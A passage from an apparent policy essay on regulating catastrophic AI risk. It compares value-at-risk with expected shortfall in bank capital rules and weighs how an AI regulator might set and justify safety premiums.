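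Bank regulators faced a similar weakness. They used to base capital requirements for trading losses on "value-at-risk", a percentile of the possible losses that doesn't reflect how bad the losses beyond it could be. Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR* reports that international regulators proposed replacing it with "expected shortfall", the average loss beyond a chosen percentile. They adopted the change so that banks would account for "tail risk", according to The Philippine Star's *Basel issues revised minimum capital requirements* (2016).

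An AI regulator could likewise average the true risk over the worst 5% of possibilities. The result would be 80% for the system with a 4% chance of disaster, about 200 times the limit for the version without a backup, and 2.4 times the limit for the version with a backup. This measure separates the three systems, but it again requires an estimate of q. If the regulator compared this average directly with the limit, even the version with a backup would fail, so the regulator would be adding caution that needs its own justification.

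Under the third kind of rule, the regulator has to give that justification openly. It might divide the limit by 1.5 because nobody can reverse the release, or because the public dislikes unknown odds, and the version with a backup would still pass. If the regulator divided the limit by 2, that version would fail. The claimed risk alone would use up the whole reduced limit, so practically no evidence about the safety argument could change the result, and the developer would have to make the system safer.

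This rule leaves the size of the premium to judgement, so an official could also raise it because a system might kill more people, and severity would then count twice. The regulator can make this harder by publishing the reason for the premium and what would end it, such as the completion of a study.
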